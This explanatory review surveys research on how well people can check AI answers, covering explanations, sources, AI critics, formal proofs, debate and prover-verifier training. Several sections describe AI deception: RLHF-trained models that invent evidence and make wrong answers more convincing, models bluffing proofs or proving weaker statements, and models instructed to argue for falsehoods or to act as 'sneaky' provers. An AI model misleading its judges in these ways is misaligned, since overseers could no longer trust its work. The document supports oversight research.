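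Acceptance rates near 100% leave little room for a difference between valid and invalid arguments, so the table doesn't establish that people can't tell them apart when the conclusion is believable. Suppose someone who accepts 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones becomes much more willing to say "valid", with no change in their ability to tell the two apart. In the usual statistical model of such judgements, by the time they accept 92% of invalid arguments, they will accept over 99% of valid ones. The gap will have shrunk from 38 percentage points to about 8.

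In the 1983 data the gap was zero, so the ceiling may not explain all of it. But when Trippas and colleagues combined 22 later studies with 993 participants, they found that believability generally affected how readily people called an argument valid, not how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones. The effect also depended on people's reasoning ability.

A judge who only needs to know whether an AI's answer is true can reasonably consider how plausible the answer is. But belief bias does harm when the judge is supposed to check the reasoning. A judge who approves a faulty method because it produced a right answer will be unprepared when the same method produces a wrong one. A second AI may not catch the fault either, since language models have a similar bias, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

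*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice bad logic in arguments written by AI. The 589 American participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a "true" or "false" label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

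Wrong labels raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive explanations.

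When the AI argued that a false headline was true, people believed the headline less if the argument was logically invalid. But when the AI argued that a true headline was false, invalid arguments worked about as well as valid ones. This suggests that people weren't simply spotting bad logic, since that should have weakened invalid arguments in both cases. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a logical argument to accept something false. The experiment used only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation each, so the valid and invalid arguments may also have differed in other ways.

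Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. People who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their ratings when the AI agrees with them, so the deceptive explanations weren't necessarily more convincing.

### Explanations compared with sources

Judges can also check a claim against its source. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with reading an AI's explanation. Each of 80 people judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, intending them to be hard to judge. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages, some saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, and some saw both. Others saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. In the single explanations, GPT-3.5's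 verdict was correct for 78% of claims.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the single explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They spent about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But people who read the explanation were right 87% of the time when it was correct and only 35% when it was wrong, which was worse than people who had no help. Part of this fall occurred because the claims with wrong explanations were harder. People with no help also did worse on those claims, but by only 12 points.

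People who saw both the passages and the explanation took slightly longer than people who saw only the passages, and their accuracy was not significantly different. Each group had only 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People who saw explanations on both sides mostly chose the side that seemed stronger. This protected them from some errors but made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. GPT-3.5 could make a false claim sound convincing by inventing a fact, as when it ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins instead of fifth.

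Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-OSS:20b. The model extracted answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible errors. The 162 participants checked the answers against the full article, three passages from it or an AI explanation.

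| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are derived from the accuracy and acceptance rates and assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and the groups were about equally confident. But people who read AI explanations were significantly worse at recognising wrong answers.

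These participants had some reason to trust the explanations, because they were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Irons and colleagues had actually asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against an answer instead. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to one-sided arguments that they believe come from an independent check. An AI asked to look for errors might have helped them more.

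For short facts such as a location, accuracy was similar whatever people read. For lists and summaries, people who read the full article did significantly better than those who read the AI explanation. They also did better than those who read passages, but that difference could have been due to chance. A few passages may leave out something people need to judge a summary.

In both experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so whether explanations or passages lead to more correct judgements depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates in the tables, explanations would do better if the AI were right more than about 70% of the time in Si and colleagues' experiment, or 74% in Irons and colleagues'. If Irons and colleagues' AI were right 95% of the time, people reading its explanations would judge about 95% of answers correctly but still miss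 60% of the errors. A developer who needs people to find errors should therefore prefer passages, even if explanations produce higher overall accuracy.

### When an explanation gives a judge something to check

An AI's explanation is evidence for its answer only if the AI would be less likely to produce such a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. If its explanations are equally convincing whether its answers are right or wrong, a judge who was 75% sure of an answer before reading the explanation should still be 75% sure afterwards.

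Suppose the explanation contains a calculation that the judge can redo. Redoing it exposes a mistake in 60% of wrong answers and, because the judge sometimes slips, seems to expose one in 5% of right answers. If the calculation works out, the odds that the answer is right rise from 3:1 to about 7:1, so the judge should be 88% sure. If it doesn't, the odds fall to 1:4, and the judge should be 20% sure. A judge who is impressed by the calculation but doesn't redo it gets none of this benefit.

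People can look for contradictions in an explanation without outside knowledge. When participants in Si and colleagues' study saw a wrong explanation and still judged the claim correctly, about 41% of them said they had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details showing that the claim was true.

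Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an AI, whose responses came with or without explanations and clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. The result for contradictions is less certain because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained any. The researchers also didn't assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful.

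In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an explanation help people judge whether a claim is true. They used an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of the human raters. The researchers therefore accepted the AI's verdict on the other sentences and looked for ways to help people judge these 280.

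Without help, individual raters were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. Search results and quotations raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could have been due to chance. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided raters where it was wrong. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences.

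The quotations probably helped by making the raters' task manageable. The system guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page, so raters only had to decide whether the page was trustworthy and supported the sentence. When raters with quotations judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, 91.3% of final verdicts were right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

By a later round, raters from the same pool had improved with practice, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate on the uncertain sentences. How much quotations help also depends on how good the search is. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained everything a reader needed for only 81.5% of the claims.

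### Checking programs and proofs

Computer programs and mathematical proofs seem to give judges the most to check. A person can run a program and compare its output with the right answer. A mismatch means the program has a fault, but a program that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but the wrong one for 2100.

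A reader has to check every step of an ordinary written proof, because it can't be run like a program and a single bad step can invalidate the whole. If a reader judges each step correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of judging every step of a 50-step proof correctly is 61%.

Polished writing can hide a flawed step in a proof. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) discusses First Proof, a test in which mathematicians collected ten questions from their own unpublished research. The AI systems the mathematicians tried failed nearly all the questions but produced long, well-formatted proofs without indicating that they were stuck. The failures included invented citations and "premise smuggling", in which a proof relies on an assumption that nobody has established. Readers can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but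 a smuggled premise is harder to spot because the steps after it may be valid.

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of AI answers to the 2025 US mathematics olympiad, notes that human contestants usually have a clear sense of whether they have solved a problem, while the models almost always claimed that they had. *IMProofBench* (2025) found that models also tended not to give up on research-level problems, and mathematicians judged that 10% of the models' solutions revealed fundamental misunderstandings. Newer models can prove much more, so any one of their proofs is more likely to be right, but readers still can't take a confident, complete-looking proof as a sign that the model has succeeded.

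These studies don't show how many errors people miss, because the experts' own verdicts decided what counted as an error. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues doesn't show this either, because its maths students had to judge only final answers, not every step of a proof.

The evidence for programs is more direct. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that AI models caught more bugs in code than contractors OpenAI paid to review it. The models also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks other than programming.

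### AI critiques

Confirming a mistake is often easier than finding it, so researchers have trained AI models to point out possible mistakes for people to check. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues then trained models to critique code. People preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors.

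The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer into changing correct code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. Jain and colleagues note that the combined team did not do better than the AI in this experiment.

AI checkers have since found mistakes in work that had passed expert review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on published papers on AI. In a sample of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes. Human experts confirmed 263 of them (83%) and considered 86 of those substantive. The experts judged the checker's analysis but didn't search the papers for other mistakes, so the sample doesn't show how many the checker missed. The checker's explanations may also have persuaded them to confirm some doubtful cases.

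*PRISM* (2026) measured how many flaws reviewers found in research papers. The best AI reviewer raised 64% of the critical flaws on a pooled list, compared with 31% for human reviews. About 3.6% of the flaws it raised were invalid, compared with about 16.2% for another AI reviewer. Both rates are minimums, because the method for identifying invalid flaws tended to count doubtful ones as valid.

People using such a critic may wrongly assume that a paper is sound when the critic finds no critical flaw. Suppose half of all papers have one critical flaw, and the critic finds 64% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. A paper in which it finds no critical flaw still has a 26% chance of containing one. A judge can check each objection the critic raises, but its output gives no clue to the flaws it missed.

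### What a machine-checked proof settles

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write the definitions, the statement and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so the author's reputation and the quality of the prose can't affect the result.

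If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions behind it, unless the kernel has a bug. An author can add a false axiom, which might make almost anything provable, but Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, any number divided by zero equals zero, because it is convenient for every division to have a result. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that there is a number x for which 1/x = 0. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics, but Lean would accept a proof that uses x = 0. A statement can also be true only because nothing fits its description. An AI could prove any claim about all even prime numbers greater than two, since there aren't any.

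The same problem arises when people prove that a program meets a specification, a formal description of what it should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even then, the proof does not cover anything the specification leaves out, such as the program's running time.

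Checking a formal statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, because a theorem with thousands of lines of proof may take only a few lines to state. But those lines may depend on many definitions, which the reader also has to understand. Readers can check a definition by trying it on familiar cases. For example, a formal definition of "prime" that includes the number 1 is not the usual one, whatever the AI has proved with it. Two people can also formalise the claim separately and then ask for a machine-checked proof that their versions are equivalent.

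A reader who already believes a theorem may not notice that its formal statement is weaker than intended. An AI that writes the formal statement itself may also prove an easier version when it cannot prove the intended claim. It is therefore safer for people to settle the formal statement before the AI starts the proof, and to check afterwards that neither the statement nor its definitions have changed.

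## What happens when an AI is trained or told to convince

Few AI answers come with a machine-checked proof, so developers often train models on whether people approve of their answers. But people approve of some wrong answers, so a model can get more approval either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

### Approval and correctness

Suppose a model gets half its questions right, and judges approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% of its answers overall. After further training, they approve 70%. The model may now get 75% of the questions right and be no better at fooling judges. Or it may still get only half of them right, while judges now approve 60% of its wrong answers. A developer who knows only the approval rate can't tell which happened.

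*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between an output's correctness, its human rating and its learned reward. Establishing correctness can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do for every output. Human ratings usually come from one person with limited time, who may overlook subtle errors or give too much credit to long, assertive answers. Even these ratings are too expensive to collect for every output during training, so RLHF uses a reward model to predict them.

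Sometimes a generator exploits faults in the automatic reward that people don't share. One earlier summarising model, for example, got high automatic scores for summaries that people could barely read. People can notice such failures and reject the output. But a reward model can also learn raters' weaknesses, such as a liking for confident rhetoric, and a generator that exploits these may mislead people as well.

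How far this happens probably depends on what else the generator can learn. In the example above, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 40% to 80%, and so does making the wrong answer look as good as a right one. A generator that cannot find the right answer can only make the wrong one look better.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test how RLHF affects human judges. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories and questions came from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues also used. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs to solve programming puzzles from a dataset called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle, 34 on average.

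The researchers trained the story model in two ways. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two models' answers they prefer. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the coding model for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

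People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 story judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes to check each answer against the story. The 10 programming judges were students who knew Python, and had ten minutes to read each program and run it on their own tests. Judges rated the chance that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as accepting it.

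| | Stories, reward from verdicts on arguments | Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. After the model was trained on verdicts, the story judges were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

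Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results either. Story judges used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes with the trained model. The researchers had dismissed recruits who did very badly in a practice round, including some who just agreed with the model, so less carefully chosen raters might do worse.

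Judges' comments suggest why the wrong outputs became harder to catch. The story model's arguments contradicted themselves less often and used evidence that looked more relevant, though some of it was invented. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed.

Judges also became more confident in wrong outputs. On the story task, they more often gave wrong answers a 100% chance of being correct. On the programming task, they more often gave faulty programs a 75% chance, perhaps because they knew that the problems were hard and that they might have missed a bug.

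These percentages are hard to interpret because of how the researchers paid the judges. Programming judges earned $9 for a right verdict given with certainty and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and saying "unsure" always earned $2. A judge who thought their verdict had a 60% chance of being right could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty but only $3.20 for claiming 75%. Even a judge who had no idea would earn the most on average by claiming certainty. Story judges earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever their confidence.

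Neither bonus was a proper scoring rule, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the judges' confidence ratings as true probabilities. But the bonuses were the same for outputs from before and after training, so they don't explain why confidence in wrong outputs rose.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. But this training didn't reward the story model for explaining its answers well, and the model's arguments often left judges unsure.

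### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the story model had rarely seen enough of the story to answer the question. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after 482. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information.

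The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the text. Training therefore gave the generator little chance to learn to answer correctly and little incentive to do so. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the generator chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

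They then repeated the training with the general reward model, the kind based on Chatbot Arena, but gave both models the full story, used a newer generator (Llama 3.1) and had it reason before answering. The new generator's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original's had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. In the critics' appendix, the rise is from 36% to 70%. The lower starting point may be because responses early in training often ran out of space before giving an answer.

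To find out how much the missing text mattered, the critics removed it again but kept their other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from access to the full story. But accuracy did not fall as the learned reward rose, although it had when they reran the original training. The original result therefore seems to have depended partly on the older model or the way it was prompted. However, a model could be learning to sound more convincing even if its accuracy stays at chance.

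The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. The critics did not repeat this training, and they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on judges.

Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have the same problem. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human raters who don't have time to check a long document. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. A table in their paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the paper doesn't mention that the stories given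 to the generator were cut short.

Raters are often rushed, but even the judges in this experiment could check some claims against the story in three minutes. Earlier studies that hid the story from judges gave them other help, such as quotations that a program had checked against the text. A developer training a model to answer questions about documents would also normally make sure it could read them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF usually does. It is better evidence about models that can't find the right answer but are still rewarded for convincing answers, which could also happen when questions are too hard.

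The findings about judges are more secure. The critics did not rerun the human study, and they dispute how the models became misleading, not whether they misled people. Although the judges had the full text of the story, they accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one. A judge's false positive rate with one model may therefore be a poor predictor of their rate with another, even if both models are equally accurate.

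Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. It remains unclear how strong the effect is when developers use paid raters and give both models the information they need.

### Models told to argue for wrong answers

Researchers can also study misleading arguments by telling a model to make them, so there is no doubt about why it misleads. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took it alone, while others discussed each question in a live chat with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the chat partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

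Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human advisers earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their adviser might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| | Alone | With a person | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the adviser argued for the right answer | – | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the adviser argued for the wrong answer | – | 62.4% | 55.1% |
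| Accuracy overall | 70.2% | about 70% | about 69% |
| Average confidence | 66.5% | 75.3% | 78.9% |

The overall figures for people with advisers are simple averages of the two rows above them. People who took the quiz alone were slightly underconfident. Those who had Claude's help were about as accurate but 12 points more confident, which made them overconfident by about ten points. A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 had a similar result. People working alone were right 75.3% of the time and had 68.8% confidence, while those with the model were right about 71% of the time and had 78.7% confidence.

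Claude's arguments for the wrong answer lowered people's accuracy by 15 points, and its arguments for the right answer raised it by 12. But people who are already right 70% of the time have less room to improve than to get worse. Measured in odds, the two effects were nearly equal, so Claude was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. Those arguments doubled the odds of a correct choice from about 2.4:1 to 4.7:1, and arguments for the wrong answer roughly halved them to 1.2:1.

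People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. However, 12 of the questions were easy enough that more than 90% of the people who took the quiz alone were right on each. Some questions asked for short-term forecasts, where the advisers didn't know the answer either and had only a recent trend to go on. Excluding the forecasts, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by about 19 when it argued for a wrong one.

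The adviser was wrong half the time, so the effects of its good and bad advice nearly cancelled out. If people responded the same way to an adviser that argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time, its advice would raise their accuracy.

The share of people who followed Claude's wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question in the quiz, while the share who followed its right ones did not fall significantly. People may have learned to doubt Claude from questions they knew the answer to. After they had confidently rejected one of its wrong arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. People with human advisers showed no such change.

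Knowing that the adviser was an AI did not protect people, since 91% of those paired with Claude recognised this. Claude's wording may have mattered more. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human advisers, and hedged less. It also used more absolute words such as "completely", and advisers who used more of these words were more persuasive. Liu and colleagues think this may explain part of Claude's advantage, but they only counted the words and did not test the same argument with and without them.

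*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI could either increase or decrease people's belief in conspiracy theories, though models that argued against the theories produced more of the largest changes in belief. A later correction reversed the increase in belief. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. How easily an AI misleads people therefore depends on its instructions and training as well as on the people.

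A model can become less accurate without being told to argue for something false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change people's opinions on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults. In one method, a reward model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. This made openly available models about 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement.

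Telling models to provide facts and evidence also raised their average persuasive effect, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. But the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The experiment adds some support to Wen and colleagues' concern, because choosing replies for their effect on people did not also select for accuracy. But the incentive was stronger than in ordinary RLHF, because the researchers deliberately rewarded persuasion rather than general approval. The experiment also did not test whether people's judgements became less accurate, since opinions on political issues can't be marked right or wrong.

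### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can instead reward models for answers that are both right and easy to check. Rewarding correctness alone may not be enough. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model got many more answers right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

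Kirchner and colleagues therefore added a much smaller model, called the verifier, which had to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, called the prover, tried to write solutions that the verifier would accept. It aimed for correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

Training went in rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers trained the verifier on right and wrong solutions, including those from earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against it. The prover's reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was above or below the average for that problem:

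| Verifier's score | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average, solution right | + margin above average | − margin above average |
| Above average, solution wrong | − margin above average | + margin above average |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful solution that scored 0.8 above average would receive a reward of +0.8 if it was right and −0.8 if it was wrong. In the next round, the verifier trained on convincing mistakes from the sneaky role. As the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could still recognise as correct. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues similarly trained a model to sound convincing only when it was right, but their listener judged tone and detail, while this verifier judged whole solutions.

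The aim was to train a helpful prover that always produces correct solutions the verifier accepts (completeness), and a verifier that never accepts a wrong solution from a sneaky prover of the same kind as the helpful one (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the game, a verifier and helpful prover have both properties exactly when they are part of a stable outcome in which no player gains by changing strategy. Real models only approximate this. In the experiments, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, but training worked poorly when the verifier was extremely small or as large as the prover.

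The researchers then checked whether solutions that were easier for the small verifier to judge were also easier for people. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and again had 45 seconds for each, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions in later rounds.

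By the end of training, people could judge these solutions about as well as those the model had written beforehand, and the model solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only on correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

There is less evidence on whether people can resist solutions written to mislead them. In a pilot study, ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's errors, but the share fell over the rounds as the errors became subtler. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The pilot also included a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. The contractors' accuracy on those solutions did not change significantly over three rounds.

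The helpful and sneaky provers were one model given different instructions, so the training also made it better at producing subtle errors on request. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such errors to train AI critics. Before releasing the model, a developer would have to consider whether users could get it to act as the sneaky prover.

The method has been tested only on fairly easy maths problems, and training the prover and verifier requires problems with known answers. Some of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable, because the prover had to solve each problem and explain the solution in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues propose letting one model reason in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a solution that people can check. They also warn that training a model to make its reasoning look good could encourage it to hide its intentions.

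## Judging one adviser or two opposing ones

People who judge a single AI's argument have to find its flaws themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested letting two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers call this method "debate" and usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

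### How debate and consultancy work

Michael and colleagues tested both methods with questions about science fiction stories that the advisers could read and the judge could not. In a debate, the judge first reads the question and two possible answers, one of them right, and gives the probability that each is right. Two debaters, each randomly assigned one of the answers, write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then take turns. On each turn, the judge can ask questions or explain what still seems doubtful, and updates the probabilities. The debaters can quote short passages, and software highlights genuine quotations so the judge can tell they come from the story. After each round, the judge either asks for another or ends the debate, and the final probabilities are the verdict.

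Consultancy follows the same steps as debate, but with one adviser, who gets twice as much space per turn. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters deal with a single system that may be arguing for something false.

They scored the judge by the log score, minus a small deduction for each extra round:

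score = log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's credence in the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The deduction for continuing does not depend on the credence, so judges still do best by reporting what they believe, but it discourages them from dragging out a session. For a judge who already gives the right answer 80%, another round improves the score only if it raises that credence to about 83%. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the credence the judge gave that debater's answer, so both debaters had the same incentive to convince the judge, whichever answer they had.

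### The advantage of arguing for the truth

Debate can help only if the debater with the right answer tends to win. Irving and his co-authors assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose a judge has to decide why a pilot in a story turned her ship around. One debater says she was low on fuel and quotes a line in which a warning light comes on. The other says she had recognised a voice on the radio, and quotes the next line, in which she taps the light and it goes out. In a consultancy, an adviser arguing that she was low on fuel would leave out the second line, and the judge would have to think to ask for it.

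This assumption can fail. A false claim may take one sentence to make and a page to refute, but debaters get equal space. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions theoretical work on obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. The judge also has to notice the refutation. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the human debates they got wrong.

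Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence for the assumption in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They ran a tournament between 20 AI debaters, again about stories, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. But for single consultants, selecting their most persuasive arguments helped them more when they argued for the wrong answer, so the judge became less accurate.

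Some of the truth's advantage in the tournament may have come from the debaters' training. Developers had trained these models to be honest, and the models sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. A model that didn't tend to concede might defend wrong answers more convincingly.

The advantage also depended on verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, AI judges became less accurate, because an adviser with the wrong answer could invent events. The AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations and no arguments, so the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side.

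### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. They also ran sessions in which GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, but the judges were always people.

| Advisers | Sessions | Judges right | ECE of final credences | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
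| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 on both sides (debate) | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, debate beat consultancy by ten points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers did not assign sessions to the two methods at random. They introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over that time. The difference in expected calibration error may also be slightly overstated, because small samples inflate this measure and there were fewer consultancies than debates.

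In all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they gave a credence of 90% or more. Even in the human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. This overconfidence hurt judges' log scores. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, better than the average in every condition except human debate. In the human debates, judges averaged about −0.76 before the deduction for extra rounds. If they had picked the same answers but always stated 84% confidence, they would have averaged −0.63.

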